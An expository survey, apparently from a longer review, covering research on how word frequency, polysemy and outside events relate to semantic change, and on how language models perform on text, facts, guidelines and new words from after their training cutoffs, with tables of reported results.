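Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022), in *Slangvolution*, separated changes in frequency from changes in meaning. They picked 100 slang words from an online slang dictionary and 100 ordinary words at random, and collected 170,135 tweets containing them from 2010 and 2020. They measured semantic change with average pairwise distance, using a language model they had trained further on Urban Dictionary text. They excluded words with too few tweets from this part of the study, leaving 80 slang words and 81 ordinary ones.

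| Average | Slang words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Senses in a dictionary | 2.07 | 3.08 |
| Change in log frequency | −0.49 | 0.53 |
| Change score (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.65 |

After correction for the growth of Twitter, the frequency of a typical slang word fell by about 38%, while that of a typical ordinary word rose by about 70%. But slang words changed less in meaning. *Duckface*, a pose for photographs, largely went out of use but kept its meaning and scored 0.39. *Inclusive* acquired a new use and scored 0.77.

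The researchers then used an algorithm to look for causes. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are unrelated when others are held constant. The remaining links ran from word type (slang or ordinary) to semantic change, frequency shift and polysemy, and from polysemy to frequency. No path led from frequency or polysemy to semantic change. Polysemous words had higher change scores, but this association disappeared once the analysis took word type into account.

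This is evidence against both laws, but it isn't very strong. A sample of 161 words has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22, which corresponds to 5% of the variance. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect, especially since its change scores are noisy. On the English part of the 2020 competition, the same measure correlated at only 0.49 with the human ranking. The study's highest-scoring word was *anticlockwise*, which seems unlikely to be the ordinary word whose meaning changed most in the 2010s. Average pairwise distance is also biased towards words with several senses, which may partly explain why ordinary words scored higher than slang.

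### New terms in scientific abstracts

Scientific vocabulary changes quickly, and experts can say which terms have changed. *Beyond frequency measures* compared titles and abstracts from 2010 with later ones, using 32,336 astrophysics papers from 2010 and 2024 and 8,413 language-technology papers from 2010 and 2020. An expert in each field labelled up to 500 terms, chosen mainly because they had become more frequent. After exclusions, 133 of 498 astrophysics terms and 131 of 390 language-technology terms counted as having changed in meaning.

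The study tested whether words that become more frequent also tend to change in meaning, not whether frequent words are more stable. The answer depended on the measure. The study ranked the terms by growth in frequency and by several distances between contextual embeddings, then checked how many of the top 50 the expert had marked as changed.

| Ranking by | Astrophysics | Language technology |
|---|---|---|
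| Growth in popularity | 62% | 48% |
| Regularised Hotelling distance | 60% | 54% |
| Cosine distance | 28% | 34% |
| All labelled terms, for comparison | 27% | 34% |

Cosine distance did no better than picking terms at random. The Hotelling distance also compares a term's average vectors from the two years, but it accounts for how much the individual vectors vary in each direction. It did much better at the top of the list, though it was only weakly related to the expert's labels over the full list.

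Among the terms that had changed, the correlation between Hotelling distance and growth in a term's frequency was 0.65 in astrophysics and 0.69 in language technology. For cosine distance, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14. The strong correlations may partly reflect noise, since terms that grew quickly were often rare in 2010. When the researchers replaced the Hotelling distance with a measure of how unlikely that distance was to arise by chance, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.26.

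A term can become more common without changing its meaning. *Dataset* became much more common in language technology while its contexts stayed almost the same, whereas the contexts of *neural network* changed as it became common. However, on a subset of the language-technology terms, a second expert accepted only 30% of the first expert's "changed" labels. The expert labels in this study are therefore a weak standard, and small differences between the methods mean little.

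### Words that connect different topics

Frequency and polysemy may both depend on a word's place among other words. In *Evolution on the Lexical Workbench*, Studdiford, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 350 adjectives that appeared in every decade of a corpus of American texts from 1820 to 2000. They built a network for each decade by linking words that occurred close together. Their main finding concerns betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. If *bank* is the only link between words about money and words about rivers, every path from one group to the other goes through it, and its betweenness is high.

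They measured each adjective's semantic richness from the nouns it described. *Small*, for example, can go with *house* and *town*, but also with *talk*. They then tested whether one property predicted another in later decades better than the reverse. Because they ran about 2,500 tests, they counted a result only if it passed a very strict threshold.

Betweenness was the only one of the 14 centrality measures that consistently predicted later richness, and the effect was strongest over 100 years. Betweenness also predicted lower frequency after 10 to 30 years but higher frequency after 100. Frequency and richness did not consistently predict each other. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that words connecting topics appear in more varied contexts and so have more opportunities to acquire new uses.

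Their two measures of richness gave conflicting results, though. The later uses of adjectives with high betweenness were spread more evenly over different directions of meaning than those of other adjectives, but covered a narrower range. Betweenness also overlaps with Hamilton and colleagues' polysemy score, since both tend to be high when a word's neighbours have few links to one another. The study can therefore be read as supporting a weaker version of the law of innovation, in which diverse contexts lead to new uses. However, it covers only adjectives that survived for almost two centuries, and although betweenness predicts later uses, both may have a common cause.

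### Possible causes

Rare words may change because people learn them imperfectly. Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths showed in 2010 that this can happen without anyone preferring a new form. In their model, each learner estimates how common the competing forms are from a limited sample of the previous learner's speech, then produces the speech the next learner hears. The proportions drift at random, and rare words disappear faster. The same reasoning applies to senses. If a sense accounts for 10% of a word's uses, a learner who hears the word 10 times has a 35% chance of never encountering that sense. After 100 uses, the chance is about 0.003%.

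Bowern (2019), in *Semantic Change and Semantic Stability*, similarly argues that speakers reinterpret or replace rare words more easily because they have less information about them. Neighbours can understand a word differently for a long time without realising it. For example, some Americans treat *cobweb* and *spiderweb* as synonyms, some reserve *cobweb* for collapsed webs, and others distinguish the two by whether a spider is still there.

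A second explanation is that speakers resist new uses of common words, through social pressure or habit. The German linguist Hermann Paul suggested in 1880 that repeatedly hearing the usual meaning of a frequent word corrects any deviation. If this is right, common words should be stable even among adults who already know them, and people should avoid a new use even when they understand it. If learning errors are the main cause instead, most change should happen as new speakers learn the language, and it should depend on how many examples they hear.

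Baumann, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic micro-dynamics as a reflex of occurrence frequency*, tried to separate these explanations by studying a short period. They followed 2,997 words through Austrian newspapers and magazines from 1998 to 2018, month by month, and measured how much the network of similar words around each one changed. The networks around frequent words fluctuated less. The researchers argue that 20 years is too short for a new generation to have caused this, so adults themselves must use frequent words more consistently.

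The argument is reasonable, but the effect is very small. An increase of one standard deviation in frequency lowered variability by only 0.03 standard deviations, and the effect was reversed for words with small networks. Adults also keep learning rare words, so imperfect learning remains a possible explanation. Preliminary results in Baumann's talk give some further support to habit or conformity, because frequent English words were more stable even when the analysis controlled for the age at which people learn them. But words learned early were more likely to gain senses, which neither explanation obviously predicts.

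Both explanations concern frequency. For polysemy, Hamilton and colleagues suggested that words with many senses have more senses that are rarely used, and that these are unstable for the same reason as rare words. If a word occurs 1,000 times and one of its senses makes up 1% of its uses, people see that sense only 10 times. On this account, change in polysemous words should be concentrated in their minor senses, and the number of senses should not matter once the frequency of each sense is known. Researchers could test this directly with estimates of how a word's uses divide among its senses in each decade, like those for the 3,500 English words, but not with a change score for the whole word, which mixes the senses together.

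Finally, many causes of semantic change lie outside language. Carling et al. (2023) describe it as typically resulting from unpredictable social, cultural and historical developments. Technology gave *cell* its mobile phone sense, and a change in research methods altered what scientists mean by *language model*. If such causes dominate, change should cluster around particular topics and dates, and frequency should be a weak predictor of which words change, so even a common word could change quickly.

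In the Austrian data, for example, *transparent* moved away from glass and fabrics towards technology and regulation while becoming more frequent. More generally, when a word's range of similar words was expanding, a rise in its frequency went with more change in its contexts. Outside causes explain this pattern more easily than learning errors or conformity do, because a new topic can make a word more common and give it new uses at the same time.

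## How models do on text from after their training cutoff

New topics change how people use words and make new text less like the text that existing language models learned from. Researchers use the term "temporal misalignment" for a difference in date between the text a model learned from and the text people use it on.

Comparing a model's perplexity on text from before and after its training cutoff is not enough to measure the effect of the cutoff, because the texts may differ in ways other than date. For example, the length of news articles varies from month to month and affects perplexity.

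### Two models with the same amount of text

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of the same network and tested both on the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. One model learned only from text up to September 2017. The control's training set was the same size, but it included text from 2018 and 2019 (though none of the test documents) and left out some of the oldest text to make room. Any difference between the two models' results should therefore come from the dates of their training text.

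| Corpus | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, older text only | Difference | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2007–2019 | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News, 1969–2019 | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts, 1986–2019 | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

A perplexity 6.3% higher means the probability a model typically gives the correct next word is about 6% lower, and a perplexity 16.0% higher means that probability is about 14% lower.

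The gap was largest where the control had seen the most text from the test period, so its size depends on the control as well as on the older model. A figure of 16.0% therefore doesn't measure how fast models age. But the gap also widened from month to month in all three corpora, as it should if the older model was becoming outdated. The researchers found the same pattern with other test years, with longer intervals between the training and test periods, and in German news.

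A larger model did not age measurably more slowly. The researchers trained one with 448 million weights, about 60% more than the original, on the older news text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the original's, but its disadvantage against a model trained on newer text grew at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on newer text did better than the larger one. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that they are equal, and both models were much smaller than current ones.

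Perplexity rose fastest for proper nouns and numbers. The outdated model did badly on the names of people whose political roles had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and even worse on words that had barely existed before the cutoff. Perplexity rose more slowly for common nouns, but they are so frequent that they accounted for most of the overall increase. Politics and sport changed faster than lifestyle topics. Much of the decline in performance comes from changes in who is in the news and what they are doing, which can raise perplexity even when no word has changed its meaning.

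Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a similar experiment on web pages that a crawler collected between 2013 and 2025. They trained a separate model on each year of three web collections and tested it on every other year, then calculated its excess loss:

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

Here $L(s,t)$ is the loss, or the logarithm of perplexity, of a model trained on year $s$ and tested on year $t$. Subtracting $L(t,t)$, the loss of a model trained and tested on year $t$, gives the excess loss, which corrects for some years being harder to predict. Excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap between them. It was greater when an older model was tested on newer text than when a newer model was tested on older text, probably because new pages still mention old events but old pages cannot mention future ones.

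Some of this drift comes from changes in which pages the crawler collected, rather than in how people write. In 2017 the crawler began to cover more sites, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Changes in which books Google had scanned caused the same problem for the historical corpora.

### What misalignment costs in practical tasks

Perplexity averages over every word, but many tasks depend on only a few. Lazaridou and colleagues had models answer 438 questions from memory about who held government posts in 2019. The earlier a model's training text ended, the worse it did. They also had models answer 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, with the article provided. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 out of 1. One year is a short gap, but the result makes sense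 because the answers were in the articles.

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues studied eight tasks, each with at least five years of data. For each task, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from others. They calculated a temporal degradation score, which estimates how many points a model loses for each year between its training and test examples.

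The calculation starts with a fixed test year $t$. If $S_{t'\to t}$ is the score on that year of a model trained on year $t'$, then

$$D(t'\to t)=-\left(S_{t'\to t}-S_{t\to t}\right)\times\operatorname{sign}(t'-t)$$

The part in brackets is how far the model falls short of one trained on the test year. The sign is −1 for training years before the test year and +1 for later ones. An example with invented scores for a test year of 2018 shows why the sign is needed.

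| Training year | Score on 2018 | Shortfall | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 64 | 16 | −16 |
| 2017 | 71 | 9 | −9 |
| 2018 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 2020 | 66 | 14 | 14 |

The raw scores rise until 2018 and then fall, so a straight line through them is almost flat, with a slope of 0.7. The values of $D$ rise all the way. The slope of the best line through them is

$$\frac{(-2)(-16)+(-1)(-9)+(0)(0)+(1)(6)+(2)(14)}{(-2)^2+(-1)^2+0^2+1^2+2^2}=\frac{75}{10}=7.5$$

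This model loses 7.5 points per year of misalignment. In an example in the paper, the slope is 9.09. The score for the task is the average of the slopes for all the test years. The table shows six of the eight tasks.

| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Political party of the author of a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summary of a news article | 1.38 |
| Framing of a news article | 0.98 |
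| Type of a name in a tweet (person, place, organisation) | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 |

All tasks except summarization use F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs up to 100. Reviewers seem to praise and complain about food in much the same way each year, and the trend for restaurant ratings was too weak to distinguish from chance. The two Twitter tasks use similar text, yet one score is eight times the other, so knowing how fast the language in a field changes is not enough to predict how well a model will do on later text.

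The political classifier trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on that year and 48.4, about chance level, on 2020. A change in the mix of authors may explain part of the drop. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 sample, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

Luu and colleagues distinguish language shift, in which people write differently, from task shift, in which the link between a text and its correct label changes. For example, a tweet praising the president probably came from a Democrat in 2015 and from a Republican in 2020, although its words had not changed meaning. The researchers considered the two shifts difficult to separate and did not try, so their scores measure the combined effect. A high score is not evidence that the language changed.

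Models can also do poorly on text older than their training data. The classifier trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 45.8 on tweets from 2015. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, also found a seasonal pattern in news text, where a model fine-tuned on one month did relatively well on the same month in other years.

Scores can also vary with a text's date for reasons unrelated to any cutoff. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from July 2026, on dated questions. Scores for predicting which papers a scientific article cites were lower for more recent articles, while scores on news questions were higher for more recent news. The articles ended in 2025 and the news in 2020, before OpenAI's stated cutoff for the model, so being out of date cannot explain either trend.

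### Recall and reasoning

Many test developers treat a drop in scores after a model's cutoff as a sign that the model had memorised the earlier questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined how much this drop depends on the type of question. They used a language model to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions, each needing at least five steps of reasoning. The papers covered 26 months from May 2023, and the eight models they tested had cutoffs within that period.

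On average, the models did 2.19 percentage points better on papers from after their cutoffs than on earlier papers, with a 95% range of 0.61 to 3.78. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, went from 36.8% to 40.5% on the physics questions.

The researchers then removed terms from the abstracts of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. This time, scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. On fill-in-the-blank questions from an earlier set of mathematics papers, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

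The likely explanation is that a model can fill in a blank partly from memory if it has seen the abstract, whereas working through a proof depends more on methods it has learned from many documents, which still work on a new paper. A further experiment with OLMo 2 supports this. The model's training text is public, so the researchers could pick 40 papers it had definitely seen. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, compared with 17.5% for reasoning questions.

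Rewording had a similar effect on a set of programming problems. Two older models did worse on problems from after their cutoffs, but no longer showed a clear decline once a language model had rewritten the problems without changing their solutions. Rewording a question can't give a model knowledge of an event it has never read about, and on questions from Wikipedia's record of current events it reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss only from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

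The 2.19-point improvement may come from easier questions, so it should not be taken as evidence that models get better after their cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results. All eight models answered the same questions, so an easier batch would raise all their scores at once, and the range is probably too narrow. Because theorems stay true, a test based on them can show that a reasoning skill lasts, but not how a model performs when the right answer changes.

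Forecasting can also separate recall from skill. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For events before their cutoffs, models had to forecast as if they did not know the result.

| Average Brier score | Events before the models' cutoffs | Events after |
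|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Human forecasters | 0.232 | 0.243 |

The models' forecasting error jumped at their training cutoffs, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. People found the questions about equally hard throughout. The models had been drawing on outcomes in their training data, and without those outcomes they forecast about as well as the human crowd.

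Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) made the most recent measurements in *FinCutBench*. They estimated when each model's financial knowledge runs out, then asked it for the earnings per share of 50 American companies in quarters before and after that point. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger.

| Model | Earnings recalled, before | Earnings recalled, after |
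|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | 14% |

A model can estimate a steady company's earnings fairly closely by guessing that they will be about the same as before, which probably explains the scores in the last column. To allow for differences between quarters, the researchers subtracted the change in an older model's scores on the same questions. Only the two GPT-5.6 models declined clearly more than the older model.

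The same models also had to forecast the earnings from accounts and company guidance available before each quarter began. Their errors roughly doubled in the later quarters, but those quarters were also harder to forecast, as the older model and simple rules of thumb did worse too. None of the four had a significantly larger error relative to the older model. On this task at least, the models recalled less about the later quarters but were no less able to use documents.

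The models also ranked assets by expected return. After their training cutoffs, their rankings of American assets got significantly worse relative to the older model's, but their rankings of Chinese assets did not. The models had the same kind of market data throughout, so their earlier success in the American market may have come partly from remembering how prices had moved. For three of the four models, the test covered only three months after the cutoff.

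### Cutoffs that are blurred or misreported

Because so much depends on what a model remembers, its users need to know when its knowledge ends. Li and colleagues measured this with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026, on which guessing would score 25%. To each model's monthly accuracy, they fitted a line that starts at a high level, declines, and then stays at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the end of the model's knowledge.

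| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range when resampling questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not given | June 2026 | June–July 2026 |
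| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

Several of these models were released only a few months after their knowledge ended. But the end of a model's knowledge can be gradual. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a training set contains less about its last few months than about earlier ones. The boundary also differed by topic. For Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic policy.

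*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used news instead of financial facts. It had 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, that nobody could have answered reliably in advance. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched the scores, in order of event date, for sudden drops, without a preset number to find. The table compares these drops with the cutoffs stated by the developers and those the models gave when prompted.

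| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Models are evidently a poor source for their own training cutoffs, since their information about themselves comes mainly from text that predates them and from whatever their developers add later. The dates developers gave were usually more accurate, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had learned little about the last ten months before its stated cutoff.

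Claude Sonnet 4's average mark fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops may reflect separate stages of training. This may be right for some models, but in their results at least a dozen models from nine developers drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many developers ended a training stage in the same month. A change in the questions, or in how much news was freely available on the web, would explain this more simply.

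The measured boundary also depends on the subject. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, drops appeared on the news questions in February and September 2023. On the financial questions in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the stated cutoff. It still generated claims to know the answers for periods up to early 2023.

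A model's behavior past its training cutoff depends largely on how its developers trained it to respond when it doesn't know the answer. On news questions from after each model's last drop in accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95%, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and got most of the others wrong.

Models may also treat anything unfamiliar as false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could spot fabricated citations. For four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of wrongly flagging genuine papers was 35 to 62 percentage points higher on papers from after their training. For two newer Claude models the change was about a tenth as large, although their cutoffs were not much later than those of some models that did badly. Training a model to respond better to unfamiliar material can apparently make up for a lot of missing knowledge.

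### Medical guidelines

Accuracy on news questions drops sharply after the cutoff because nobody can know the result of a match before it happens. Professional knowledge builds up more slowly. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

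GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Models got newer guidelines right less often, but the decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The researchers suggest that models do better on older guidelines because doctors and scientists have cited them more often, so they appear more often in training data. A model may also do fairly well on a guideline from after its cutoff because its training data included text about the clinical trials behind the change.

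A drop of ten percentage points at the cutoff could easily go unnoticed in this data. The questions cover guidelines from 2008 to 2026, with an average of about 38 questions per year, so the margin of error for a single year is about 15 points.

Guan and colleagues also asked models what the earlier version of a guideline had recommended, and the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current version. They then asked whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would change once, in the year of the new guideline. GPT-5's answers did so in 4% of cases and followed no consistent pattern in 78%, so it had learned both recommendations without reliably learning when each applied.

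*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper about questions on statutes, describes earlier research in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about events after their release. If a model starts with a higher score because it remembers more, its score can also fall further.

### Training on newer text

The most direct remedy is further training on recent text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), this improved how five of six small open models answered questions about events later than the new training text. The average gain was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sixth model barely changed. The new text could not have contained the answers, so the models had gained some background knowledge that helped with later events.

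For a specific task, new labels often help more than new text. The political classifier trained on labelled tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020. The score rose to 50.8 when Luu and colleagues first trained the underlying model on unlabelled tweets from 2020, and to 78.0 when they instead used labelled tweets from 2020 and no extra unlabelled ones.

Another of their tasks was classifying terms in computer science abstracts. A classifier with labels from before 2000 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010–2016. Extra recent text raised its score to 66.8, but extra text from before 2000 raised it to 66.4, so nearly all of the gain came from having more scientific text rather than newer text. The results were less clear for guessing which of two AI conferences had published a paper. Recent text raised the score of a classifier with old labels from 72.0 to 86.0, but lowered that of one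 with new labels from 85.0 to 79.4.

Thomas and colleagues found similar benefits from recent labels in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using the same number of labelled examples each time. Drawing all the examples from the latest year, rather than from every earlier year, raised accuracy on the following year by 2.63 points on average. Pretraining on only the last five years of web pages usually led to better predictions of the next year's general web pages and medical abstracts than pretraining on all available years, but made no clear difference for scientific preprints.

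### Cheaper updates

Full retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods. One, dynamic evaluation, adjusts a model's weights slightly with each new batch of text. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this on the models whose training data ended in 2017.

| Corpus | Without updates | All weights updated | Only bias terms updated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2007–2019 | 22.45 | 22.17 | 22.16 | 21.11 |
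| News, 1969–2019 | 21.33 | 20.72 | 20.96 | 18.38 |
| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 20.98 | 21.24 | 21.38 |

Updating only the bias terms, which make up less than 0.1% of the weights, worked almost as well as updating all of them. The updated model outperformed the control on scientific abstracts, but on news it closed only about a fifth of the gap. It also got worse at predicting older text, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting, which matters for an agent that has to interpret an agreement from two years ago.

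Nylund and colleagues proposed time vectors. They fine-tuned a model on a single year and subtracted its original weights:

$$\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The result, $\tau_t$, is a vector of weight changes that adapts the model to year $t$. Vectors for neighbouring years pointed in similar directions, so averaging the vectors for two years should give a model suited to the years in between. On the political tweets, models trained on only the first or last year scored 69 and 70 on the years between. Averaging their vectors raised the score to 78 without further training, while models trained on the year being tested scored 83.

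A future year requires more guesswork. The researchers took a classifier with old labels and added the difference between two other vectors, one from recent unlabelled text and one from old unlabelled text:

$$\tau_{\text{new task}}\approx\alpha_1\,\tau_{\text{old task}}+\alpha_2\,\tau_{\text{new text}}-\alpha_3\,\tau_{\text{old text}}$$

This generally improved results on later years, with larger gains for years further ahead. But the result reported for each year is the best from many settings of the three constants, and nobody could know the best setting in advance. Increasing $\alpha_1$ alone also sometimes helped, although this adds no information about the new year, so it is not clear how much of the gain came from the recent text.

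### Search and retrieval

The other approach is to give the model current documents without changing its weights. Lazaridou and colleagues' reading test suggests that this should work well when the document contains the answer, but in practice the model first has to find the right document. Guan and colleagues repeated the questions about guidelines after giving two models access to ToolUniverse and Biomni, two existing research assistants with search tools.

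| Model | Search tool | Correct, current guideline | Correct, earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | none | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The effect of search ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 14. Search helped most with earlier guidelines, which the models were worst at recalling, but even with search GPT-5 got only about half of them right. In one failure the researchers examined, the model found the correct guideline but gave the wrong answer, after a web search also returned other documents that may have contradicted the guideline. Newer models with better search tools may well do better.

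Search also helps only if the model detects that it needs to look something up. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, without mentioning any date, whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed treatment or other action. Its answer relied on older American standards and did not say that they might be out of date. The European Union had made that level its legal limit in February 2024.

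## New words and new senses after the cutoff

When Llama 3.1 70B relied on old American standards for lead in the blood, it was missing a fact, but it could interpret every word of the question. Text from after a model's cutoff can also contain words, or senses of familiar words, that are absent from its training data. These gaps in meaning are harder to measure than gaps in factual knowledge, and researchers have studied them less.

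### Unknown facts, unknown words and unknown senses

A question about a fact missing from a model's training data often contains a clue that the fact is missing. If someone asks who won an election in 2027, the date alone gives a model with a 2026 cutoff reason to search or decline to answer.

An unknown word is also fairly easy to detect, because the model breaks it into pieces and assigns the result a low probability. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases that became popular around 2020–2023. New words not derived from existing ones had the highest perplexities and split into the most pieces.

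A new sense of an old word gives a model no obvious sign that it is new, because the spelling is ordinary and the model already has a meaning for the word. For example, some people now use *ice* for petrol or diesel cars that take up charging spaces for electric cars. Zheng and colleagues found that models tended to define and translate such words literally.

The resulting errors can be hard for people to spot too. One model in the study defined an *angel shot* as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, but it is a code that customers use to tell a bartender they feel unsafe and need help. A reader who didn't know the phrase would probably believe the model's definition because it is fluent and plausible. An outdated payment agent would have the same problem if people began to use "high-risk" in a new way, because it already has a usable meaning for both words.

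New words can make language models much worse at a task. Zheng and colleagues took 100 English sentences that each contained a new word or sense and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial services translate them into Chinese. The systems got 34–47% right. When an ordinary word that fitted the sentence replaced the new one, the systems got 67–73% right. They also had trouble with words that had emerged before 2020, so missing training text does not fully explain the gap. GPT-4 passed every test of its knowledge of 64 of the words, but it correctly translated only 53% of the sentences containing them. Current models are much better translators, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

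### Copying a new word from context

Lazaridou and colleagues measured how well their outdated news model predicted new words. They picked 287 words that occurred at least 50 times in the test articles from 2018 and 2019 and were either absent from the older training text or at least five times rarer there. Many were names, such as *Ardern*, the new prime minister of New Zealand, and *Novichok*, a nerve agent.

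| Words | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All words in the test articles | 22 |
| Emerging words, all occurrences | 110 |
| First occurrence in an article | 695 |
| Second occurrence, first still in context | 76 |
| Second occurrence, first no longer in context | 2,719 |

A perplexity of 695 means the model typically gave the correct word a probability of about 0.14%. The probability rose to 1.3% at the word's second occurrence if the first was still within the text the model could use.

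The improvement comes from attention, the part of a language model that lets it use earlier words when it predicts the next one. The model computes a score $s_i$ for how relevant each earlier position $i$ is to the current prediction, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose an article mentions "Jacinda Ardern" and later repeats "Jacinda". If the first "Ardern" has a score of 5 and two other positions each have a score of 1, "Ardern" gets about 96% of the weight. The model then makes "Ardern" much more probable as the next word, although its parameters contain almost nothing about her.

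The model could look back over only 1,600 tokens, roughly two or three pages, so it could not copy a word whose first mention was further back. This does not explain why its perplexity was then even higher than at a first occurrence. The two figures come from different passages, and the higher one comes only from long articles, which may have contained harder words. Current models can handle far longer texts, so this kind of failure should be rarer now.

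Copying also explains why the older and newer models did equally well on the reading test described earlier. But a model can correctly predict the second "Novichok" in an article by copying the first, even if it has not learned whether the word names a poison or a person.

The 287 words occurred 87,636 times, about 0.7% of the test text. If the up-to-date model predicted them as well as it predicted an average word, they would account for just under a fifth of the outdated model's disadvantage. This is a rough estimate, and because many of the words are names, it reflects facts as well as word meanings that the outdated model lacks.

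### Defining words from after the cutoff

Asking a model to define a new word tests more directly whether it knows the meaning. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) did this with Korean, which forms new words readily. *Gapbunssa*, for example, takes one syllable from each of three words and means a sudden awkward silence. They collected 4,271 new words, dated each by its earliest known use, and tested 21 models with cutoffs between 2021 and 2026. The table shows the average share of correct answers for words from before and after each model's cutoff.

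| Task | 13 proprietary models, before | 13 proprietary models, after | 8 open models, before | 8 open models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word on its own | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it, given one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose the word that fits a sentence, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

One example sentence raised the proprietary models' average accuracy on later words by 20 percentage points, but they still got more than two thirds of the definitions wrong. The averages include models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, correctly defining 57.5% of earlier words and 19.5% of later ones without an example, and 70.0% and 41.5% with one. Partly correct definitions counted as wrong, which lowers the scores.

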